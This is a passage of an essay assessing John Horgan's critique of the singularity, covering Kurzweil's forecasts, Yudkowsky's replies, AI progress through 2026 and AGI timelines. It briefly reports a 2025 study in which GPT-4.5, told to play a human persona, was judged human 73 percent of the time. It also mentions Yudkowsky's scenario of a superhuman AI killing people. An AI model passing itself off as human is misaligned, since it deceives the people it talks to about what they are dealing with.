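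The diagnosis may still be wrong about believers' psychology. The usual evidence for it is a remark by the technology writer Kevin Kelly, quoted by a participant in the discussion with Stross, that people who predict a utopia always expect it before they die. Grossman gives the ages and predicted dates of three forecasters in 2008. Vinge was 64 and expected the singularity by 2030, when he would have been about 86. Kurzweil was 60 and expected it in 2045, when he would be 97. Justin Rattner, Intel's chief technology officer, was 59 and expected it before 2050, when he could be about 100.

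Kelly's remark fits Kurzweil only if the medical part of his forecast comes true first, and he takes 250 supplements a day to live long enough to see the singularity. Vinge's date fits an ordinary long life better, but he thought the singularity might kill everyone, and he died in 2024. Three men are also too few to establish a pattern. Even if there is one, it could exist because people who expect the singularity as late as 2300 have little reason to speak at conferences about it.

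Horgan's charge is harder to apply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In a 2016 interview with Horgan, *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, Yudkowsky says he expects superhuman AI but denies that the results will be good by default. He describes a future in which such an AI kills the children whom charities are now saving from malaria, which is hard to see as a consoling fantasy. A critic could answer that religions have hells as well as heavens, but if dread and hope both count as religious, almost any forecast of great change would too.

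### A leader and things to sell

Horgan titled his 2009 *Newsweek* essay "Science Cult", and in *Scientific American* in 2010 he listed Kurzweil's commercial ventures: books, films, consulting, a supplements company, and courses costing as much as $25,000 at Singularity University, a California school that Kurzweil helped to found. According to *I, Robot*, Kurzweil also gave about 70 speeches a year at $30,000 each, or about $2.1 million a year.

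Kurzweil distinguishes living as long as one wants from living forever, but some of the marketing was less careful. The New York Review of Books quotes *Transcend*, the health guide he wrote with Terry Grossman, as promising readers that they can "live long enough to live forever".

Some of Kurzweil's admirers fit Horgan's description too. A Facebook group called Singularity 2045 planned to send messages to friends and strangers by 8:45 p.m. (20:45) on the first of every month, believing that greater awareness would bring the singularity sooner. At the 2009 summit in New York, the host told the audience that Kurzweil was the reason they were all there. A few people tried to start a standing ovation, but "it doesn't take", The New Atlantis (2009) reported. After Kurzweil repeated much of his talk the next day, its reporter decided that people had come "for the man, not for the ideas".

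The movement invited dissent, however, which cults usually discourage. Horgan called the 2008 summit "a revival meeting for the faithful", but its organizers let him speak there. Another speaker that day, Pete Estep, called himself agnostic about the singularity, and the investor Esther Dyson compared what scientists knew about the genome to knowing 90 words of Russian. In *John Horgan On The End Of Science*, Danaylov (2010) introduces Horgan to the listeners of a singularity podcast as perhaps the best-known critic of Kurzweil.

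Aaron Saenz of Singularity Hub objected that Horgan offered ridicule in place of argument, and that the idea of the singularity didn't depend on Kurzweil alone. The first objection is only partly fair, since Horgan also cited evidence from neuroscience and medicine, but the second is correct, as Horgan learned when he interviewed Yudkowsky for Bloggingheads.tv in 2008. He later wrote that the conversation went badly because he had assumed Yudkowsky was a disciple of Kurzweil.

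By 2016 Horgan knew that Yudkowsky and Kurzweil disagreed, and he asked Yudkowsky how their views differed. Yudkowsky said that AI is a software problem, so nobody can use Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to predict when it will arrive. He doubted that merging people with machines would produce the first superhuman intelligence, and compared the idea to fitting a horse with a robotic exoskeleton when a car would still be faster. He expected neuroscience to contribute about as much to the algorithms for AI as birds had to the design of the first airplanes. The unsolved neural code is therefore a serious problem for Kurzweil's forecast but hardly affects Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky also thought that change had been slower from 1970 to 2010 than from 1930 to 1970, and he had stopped using the word "singularity" because it had too many incompatible meanings.

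Horgan also questioned Kurzweil's sincerity. Kurzweil had seemed "all too sincere" at the summit, but by 2010 Horgan wondered whether he had stopped believing and was "just spouting it" to sell his products. Kurzweil was probably sincere, given that he took 250 supplements a day, and insincerity wouldn't show that his predictions were wrong. In 2025 Geraci told the Associated Press that twenty years earlier the fantasy, "true or not, wasn't really generating a lot of money", but he thought that AI executives now had a financial incentive to say that AGI was near (Fauria, 2025, *AI apocalypse?*).

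### Neglect of real problems

Horgan wants scientists and engineers to work on poverty, climate change, epidemics and nuclear weapons instead of "escapist, pseudoscientific fantasies". Messerly grants that the singularity may not be a top research priority, but says cracking the neural code could help with many other problems. Horgan can hardly object to that research, since he calls the neural code science's most consequential problem.

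When Horgan raised the charge in 2016, Yudkowsky asked him to compare two worlds. In one, superintelligence never arrives or is easy to control, so donors to Yudkowsky's institute should have bought mosquito nets instead. In the other, people buy the nets and neglect AI, which then kills everyone the nets saved. Yudkowsky thought the second world was more probable. The disagreement is about that probability, and calling the institute's work a distraction assumes that the first world is more likely.

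There is little sign that the singularity was diverting many engineers when Horgan first complained. Vinge told the 2008 summit that hundreds of thousands of people were bringing the singularity closer without realizing it, because each improvement in their field was profitable. A doctoral student in computer science at Berkeley told Forbes (2009) that nobody he worked with had ever mentioned the idea. Many people at Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute told Geraci much the same, although 30 percent of the robot enthusiasts he surveyed had read at least one book of the kind Kurzweil and Moravec write.

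A better example of influence is Kurzweil's testimony to Congress in support of a nanotechnology bill. Geraci credits him and other advocates with helping to double federal spending on the field. But nanotechnology has ordinary uses in medicine and energy, so it isn't obvious that the spending took money away from real problems.

The forecast could do more harm to the personal plans of people who believe it. James Miller, an economist at Smith College, told the 2008 summit that believers would avoid locking up their money for decades and would skip long training, such as learning a foreign language. Anyone who has followed that reasoning since 2008 has gone eighteen years without such training.

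### Motives as evidence

Yudkowsky's main reply to Horgan was that "you're trying to forecast empirical facts by psychoanalyzing people". He illustrated the point with Good's intelligence explosion. Suppose that an AI improves itself by an amount δ, and that being smarter lets it find a further improvement of kδ, then one of k²δ, and so on. If k is less than 1, the total approaches

δ / (1 − k),

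which is 2δ when k is 0.5 and 10δ when k is 0.9. The process fizzles out. If k stays at 1.1, fifty rounds add up to about 1,160δ and the total is still growing. The value of k depends on algorithms, and nobody can estimate it by studying the people who hope that it is large.

Yudkowsky offered more relevant evidence on whether returns to intelligence run out near the human level. He pointed out that chess programs kept improving after they passed the best humans, and that humans evolved from apes without needing vastly larger brains. Neither example settles the question, since chess is a narrow game and human evolution took millions of years.

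His objection can also be stated in terms of probability. An observation supports a hypothesis only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. A promise of immortality will attract people who fear death whether or not anyone can keep it, so their enthusiasm barely changes the odds that the promise can be kept.

The same reasoning helps Horgan answer the argument that the singularity deserves respect because accomplished people believe in it. In 2010 he complained that *The New York Times* had implied this, and replied that he knew accomplished Catholics and Buddhists, whose faith didn't make resurrection or reincarnation any more credible. Suppose that impartial experts are four times as likely to endorse a true forecast as a false one. Their endorsement then multiplies the odds in its favor by four. If they would have endorsed it anyway because they found it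 comforting, the multiplier falls to one, which means their endorsement isn't evidence for or against the forecast. Horgan can use the religious comparison to cancel the support of clever believers, but he needs other evidence to show that they are wrong. He seems to agree, since in the same column he says that he bases his skepticism on comparing Kurzweil's claims with what is happening in science.

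Past prophecies might supply some of that other evidence. In 1970 the evangelical writer Hal Lindsey suggested that the end times could come within about forty years of Israel's founding in 1948, and all such predictions have failed so far. Someone who knew only that a forecast promised eternal life by a certain date should expect it to fail. But Kurzweil's forecast is also a technological prediction, and those have a mixed record. The genome forecast came true, but Grossman recalls that the AI pioneer John McCarthy expected in 1956 to finish developing artificial intelligence in six months. By 2008 McCarthy was calling the singularity "nonsense".

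### Critics since 2018

In *dude you broke the future* (2018), Stross wrote that "if it looks like a religion it's probably a religion", and in the next sentence that he saw little evidence of human-like, self-directed AI coming soon. Progress in AI since then has made that forecast look much weaker, but it hasn't made the singularity look any less like a religion.

Later critics have worried more about harm. *Silicon Valley is cheerleading the prospect of human–AI hybrids* (2024), a review of Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Nearer*, describes his vision as a pseudo-religion that promises transcendence "at the cost of extinction". Horgan had called the singularity an escapist fantasy, but this warning makes sense only if some of the technology might work. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, extends Geraci's comparison from Kurzweil and Moravec to their present-day successors.

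Adam Becker, a science journalist with a doctorate in astrophysics, makes the criticism at book length in *More Everything Forever* (2025). He describes a belief in salvation through technology that reduces every problem to a technical one, suits Silicon Valley's business interests, and promises escape from all limits, including death. His criticism is broader than Horgan's because it covers an industry as well as a forecaster.

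Becker's chapter on Kurzweil, *Machines of Loving Grace*, also covers his record of predictions. In 2010 Kurzweil graded his own predictions and found them 86 percent accurate, while some independent estimates were much lower. Because Kurzweil graded himself, it is fair for Horgan to compare him to a prophet. But many of the predictions are specific and dated, so other people can check them too, whatever they think of his motives.

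## The forecasts and Horgan's doubts since 2020

In his 2009 *Newsweek* essay, Horgan granted that researchers had built programs that translated languages, interpreted cardiograms and played championship chess, but said they hadn't come close to HAL, the computer in *2001*. He cited Marvin Minsky, an adviser on the film, who had complained that computers lacked the common sense of a four-year-old and couldn't tell cats from dogs.

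The remark about cats and dogs was nearly out of date when Horgan repeated it. Microsoft had built a website security test called Asirra on the assumption that only people could pick out the cats from twelve photos of cats and dogs. In 2008 the computer scientist Philippe Golle trained a program that classified 82.7 percent of such photos correctly. Its chance of getting all twelve right was

0.827¹² ≈ 0.10,

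so it could pass as human on about one try in ten. By early 2014 the winner of a public contest had reached 98.9 percent on the same kind of photos, which raises the chance to 0.88. Common sense took longer, and its arrival is harder to date because people don't agree on a test for it.

### The 2020 column on AI hype

Horgan assessed the field again in the Scientific American column where he recalled Hayes-Roth's failed forecast. The column appeared on December 4, 2020, according to Mind Matters (2021). Much of his evidence concerned whether outsiders could check AI companies' claims. Google had reported a program that outperformed people at diagnosing breast cancer, but other scientists complained that the company had disclosed too little of its method for anyone to test the result. One review found that only 15 percent of AI studies shared their code. The technology analyst Jeffrey Funk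 had examined 40 AI start-ups and judged many of them much less valuable than the hype implied.

At the end Horgan said that machines "will never equal, let alone surpass, our intelligence", which he called his guess and his hope.

The complaint about secrecy was fair, but secrecy didn't prove that the technology didn't work. Horgan's evidence for stagnation was weaker. He cited a study that found no clear improvement over ten years in algorithms for neural networks, the learning programs behind most modern AI. That study covered pruning, a way of making networks smaller, while the big gains came from making them larger. Horgan mentioned GPT-3, OpenAI's text-writing program, only because it had frightened a *New York Times* columnist. Two years later OpenAI released ChatGPT, which ran on a model developed from GPT-3.

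His column also appeared at an unlucky time, four days after DeepMind announced that its AlphaFold program could predict the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments. DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and John Jumper received part of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work. Manyika (2026), in *Introductory Notes*, lists the prize among several recent ones for research that joins AI and science.

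### Larson's talk on ChatGPT

In October 2023 Horgan invited Erik Larson to speak at the Stevens Institute of Technology. Larson has founded two AI companies, and Horgan had quoted his book in 2020. Horgan (2023) summarized the talk approvingly in *Cutting Through the ChatGPT Hype*, but the technical claims are Larson's. Larson admitted he was surprised that ChatGPT had overcome obstacles he had expected to remain for a long time.

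Larson had believed that a machine would need abduction, the kind of reasoning that infers the most likely cause of an observation. If the street is wet, it has probably rained, but a water tanker may have spilled its load, and choosing between the two takes general knowledge of the world. ChatGPT works by induction, continuing a text according to patterns in the enormous amount of text it was trained on. Larson thought this approach would probably not lead to general intelligence. He called ChatGPT's fabrications "fatal" because nobody could predict which questions would produce them. He also suspected that this unreliability was why businesses had been slow to adopt it.

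On businesses he was right at the time. US Census Bureau surveys found that under 4 percent of American firms were using AI in late 2023, but the share had passed 9 percent by mid-2025. Anthropic, which sells mainly to businesses, reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026, about twelve times as much as a year earlier, although it also reported an operating loss. (ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users, a figure that The Yale Review's *What Was AI?* (2026) gives for February 2026, are mostly members of the public and say little about firms.)

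Larson's "dead end" claim looks mistaken. The strongest systems of late 2026 descend from the models he was describing, with further training by trial and error and access to tools such as search engines and code. They often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Larson could reply that these additions supply what ChatGPT lacked in 2023, but that would mean language models could be built upon, so they were not a dead end. His point about unpredictable errors has held up better, since the newest models still make things up.

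### What Horgan says in 2026

In his column of February 26, 2026, Horgan admits that he didn't foresee ChatGPT or how fast the public would adopt it. He asks whether AI will lead to real scientific breakthroughs, cures for cancer and schizophrenia, or solutions to the cosmic mysteries, and answers, "I doubt it." He also calls AI "catastrophic for the whole enterprise of serious intellectual inquiry". His evidence is that almost all his students use it almost all the time and fear they are becoming dependent on it, and that scientists are using it to produce papers faster than ever.

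Horgan's criticism in 2009 was that the machines were too weak, but he now worries about what they do to people who rely on them. In an interview with Matthew Sheffield that Flux (2026) published in May, he says that he hates AI and is "very poorly equipped even to argue about it" because he tries to stay away from it. He takes quantum computing more seriously than language models, though he admits that this may be irrational. Given these admissions, his opinion of what AI can do shouldn't carry much weight by itself.

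One of his supports has also become less secure. In February he cited a 2023 study in *Nature* as evidence that applied science is running out of gas along with pure science. Its authors, among them the economist Russell Funk, had measured how "disruptive" papers and patents are with a score that can be written as

(F − B) / (F + B + R).

Here F is the number of later works that cite a paper but none of its references, B the number that cite both, and R the number that cite only the references. A paper that makes its predecessors obsolete scores near 1. So does any paper whose reference list is missing from the database, because B and R are then zero. Suppose that the true average is 0.1 in every decade, but the database has lost the references of a tenth of the older papers. Their average comes out at

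0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.19,

and disruption seems to have fallen by almost half when nothing has changed.

Belgian researchers made essentially this objection in *Nature* in August 2026. Funk and his colleagues replied that the decline still appears in the critics' own data. They also said that about a fifth of that data, including 456 *For Dummies* guides, isn't research. Horgan (2026) recounts the dispute in *Ass-Kissing AI Agents Are Disrupting My Life*. An AI agent called Wren emailed him a summary of it and offered a fuller brief for $30. AI still "freaks me out", he writes, but the email's emphasis on fact-checking impressed him. Wren also told him that both papers were behind a paywall and that it hadn't read them in full. This one email is a small example of AI helping with the kind of inquiry that Horgan expects it to ruin.

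Thorp (2026), in *Hating and loving AI in 2026*, writes that bad summaries, fake images and careless AI reviews are degrading the literature, but that the journal *Science* can use AI to catch altered images and check that authors have posted their data. His account supports Horgan's worry about quality but not the word "catastrophic".

### Breakthroughs, cures and cosmic mysteries

In mathematics, Horgan's doubt about breakthroughs proved wrong in less than a year. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s. It concerns two quantities computed from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. The minus signs allow shortcuts that let a computer find the determinant of an n-by-n table in roughly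 n³ steps. The proofs establish that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, and that the number of additions and multiplications it requires grows faster than any fixed power of n. An AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, appeared the same month.

These results are hardly ironic science, since both VP ≠ VNP proofs have versions that a computer has checked. Horgan could still say that mathematics isn't science, because mathematicians don't test their results against nature.

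The medical evidence is more mixed. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* in which its diagnostic system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83 percent of the time and physicians with reference materials 36 percent. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 percent. Hayes-Roth's 1984 forecast looks much better after this than it did in 1998. But Horgan asked about cures, and AI has not cured cancer or schizophrenia. Better diagnosis doesn't help much where doctors have no good treatment.

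It also hasn't explained how the universe began, how life began or how matter becomes conscious. More intelligence may not be enough to explain the first two, since the evidence may be gone. Horgan ended *The End of Science* by imagining that a superintelligent machine would only become more baffled by its own existence. He told Sheffield that the idea came partly from a drug trip. Nobody can yet test whether such a machine would react this way. In *Science After Super Intelligence* (Nautilus, 2026), Christopher Kempes and David Krakauer expect scientists to have more to do than ever.

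### "The Death of Proof"

In 1993 Horgan argued in *Scientific American* that computer experiments and machine-generated proofs were displacing traditional proof, and suggested that Andrew Wiles's new proof of Fermat's Last Theorem might be a "splendid anachronism". Mathematicians sent angry mail, and two of them named a nonexistent surface after him. In 2019 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson replied in *Death of proof greatly exaggerated* with a list of major theorems that people had since proved in the ordinary way. He added that computers might conceivably replace mathematicians someday, but that by then they might also replace science journalists. Horgan printed the rebuttal in full in *Okay, Maybe Proofs Aren't Dying After All*. In *Should Machines Replace Mathematicians?*, Horgan (2023) wrote that he had taken the remark about journalists for a joke and that it now seemed like a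 prophecy.

Both men were partly right. Mathematical proof is doing better than ever. Aaronson had noted in 2019 that writing proofs in a form machines can check took far too long for the insight it gave, and in September 2026 Anthropic published a complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that dozens of AI agents had written in eleven days. But Horgan had also asked in 1993 whether the great mathematicians of the next century would be "made of silicon", a question that has held up better than his headline. The argument is now about what mathematics is for. Twenty-five Fields Medalists declared that same September that AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as benchmarks, because the real goal is understanding. Horgan had made a similar point in 2023, when he compared mathematicians who depend on machines to a man who answers questions in Chinese by following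 a manual, without understanding a word.

### Kurzweil's scorecard

In 2010 Kurzweil reviewed 147 predictions he had made for 2009. He graded 115 as entirely correct, 12 as essentially correct (they came true a year or two late), 17 as partly correct and 3 as wrong. His figure of 86 percent combines the first two groups. Without the late predictions, it would be 78 percent.

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked volunteers to grade Kurzweil's predictions instead. He divided the predictions for 2009 in the 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* into 172 statements. Of the volunteers' verdicts, 42 percent were true or weakly true, 43 percent were false or weakly false, and the rest were undecided. In 2020 he repeated the exercise with the same book's predictions for 2019, using 105 statements and 34 volunteers. About 24 percent of these verdicts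 were true or weakly true, and about 67 percent were false or weakly false.

Armstrong recruited on LessWrong, a forum whose members take superhuman AI seriously, so hostility to the subject probably doesn't explain the low marks. He thought being right about half the time was good for ten-year predictions, which seems reasonable given how specific many of Kurzweil's were. Kurzweil had written, for example, that by 2009 people would create most text by dictating to speech-recognition software, which wasn't true in 2019 either. Other predictions were vaguer. John Rennie, a former editor of *Scientific American*, complained in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2010 that many had enough loopholes to make them hard to prove wrong.

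Horgan pointed to slow progress in whole fields but didn't check the dated predictions. Other people did, including Lyons, who checked the one about the supercomputer.

Kurzweil also forecast that $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ (10,000 trillion) calculations a second around 2023. In late 2022 Nvidia began selling a $1,599 graphics card, the RTX 4090, which performs about 83 trillion calculations a second at ordinary precision and up to about 1,300 trillion at the low precision that suffices for much AI. That is about 52 to 830 trillion per $1,000, so his forecast was about 12 to 190 times too high. If performance per dollar doubles every year, his date was roughly four to eight years too early. AI companies made up for this by buying far more than $1,000 worth of hardware, and by training programs on text instead of waiting for a working model of the brain.

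Kurzweil's medical dates have slipped as well. Around 2009 he often said that within about fifteen years, or by about 2024, medicine would add a year of life per year, a threshold that supporters call "longevity escape velocity". In *The Singularity Is Nearer*, published in 2024, he expects people who look after their health diligently to reach it by about 2030. The predicted date is still getting closer, since it was about fifteen years away in 2009 and about six in 2024. But the forecast is hard to test against national figures because it covers only diligent people.

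### The Turing test and the bet with Kapor

In 2002 Kurzweil and Mitch Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, bet $20,000, payable to the winner's chosen charity, on whether a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. Kapor bet that none would. He argued that human intelligence depends on having a body, emotions and a lifetime of experience, which a machine can't pick up from reading.

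Under the strict rules they agreed on, three judges each interview one computer and three people by text, for two hours per candidate. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank the four candidates by how human they seem, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the people. This second condition is odd because Kurzweil could lose the bet by chance even if the computer imitated people perfectly. A computer exactly as convincing as the people would be as likely as any of them to finish in the top half, so it would meet the condition only slightly more than half the time, with ties counting in its favor.

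Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, ran an easier version in 2025. Their judges chatted for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time and then said which was the person. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a young, internet-savvy character, judges picked it as the human 73 percent of the time. Without those instructions, the figure was 36 percent. Judges picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23 percent of the time.

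GPT-4.5 passed a Turing test four years before Kurzweil's date, and judges took it for human more often than they did the real people. The result doesn't settle the bet, because the bet gives a judge two hours, which allows far more chances to find a weakness. Larson said in 2023 that ChatGPT could easily pass unless you know how to trip it up, and a careful judge would know how. But Kapor's reason for betting against the machine now looks weaker, since GPT-4.5 learned to pass for a person largely from text.

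### 2029 and the singularity

As recently as 2023, Kurzweil's date of 2029 for human-level AI looked early. In a survey that autumn, 2,778 AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task. By late 2026, many prominent forecasters expected AGI at least as soon as Kurzweil does. Hassabis reportedly said in October that AGI was two to three years away. His DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg puts the chance of a "minimal" AGI before 2028 at 65 percent. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks by then.

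Some of these people have the financial incentive that Geraci mentioned, and other informed people expect a longer wait. In a November debate, the AI researcher Ege Erdil gave 2040 as his median date for full automation and put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at about 20 percent. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI's abilities will keep growing quickly, but argue that its effects will come more slowly because people and organizations take time to adapt. On their view, Kurzweil could be right about 2029 and wrong about how fast life changes afterward. Horgan's guess that machines will never equal us is now far from most of these forecasts, and his only argument for it in 2020 was that the mind is mysterious.

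Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, went further than any of them. He wrote in June 2025 that "we are past the event horizon", and in 2026 he said that we are already in the singularity, which critics disputed. Horgan has little patience with such talk. He ran a column titled "The Singularity Cult" in October 2025, according to the list in *About Cross-Check*. In *Seven Limits of Knowledge*, Horgan (2026) says that tech moguls seem to believe their own claims, a kinder suspicion than the one he once had about Kurzweil. In *A New Age of Mathematics Has Arrived*, the science writer Philip Ball (2026) recognizes how much AI has changed mathematics but still sees "a hair-raising fever dream of techno-utopianism" behind its development.

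Whether Altman is right depends on which singularity he means. Good's intelligence explosion may have begun, since AI already writes most of the leading laboratories' code, though people still direct the research. AI meets Vinge's standard of superhuman intelligence in some subjects but not others. Kurzweil still expects his version around 2045, about nineteen years later than Altman claims.
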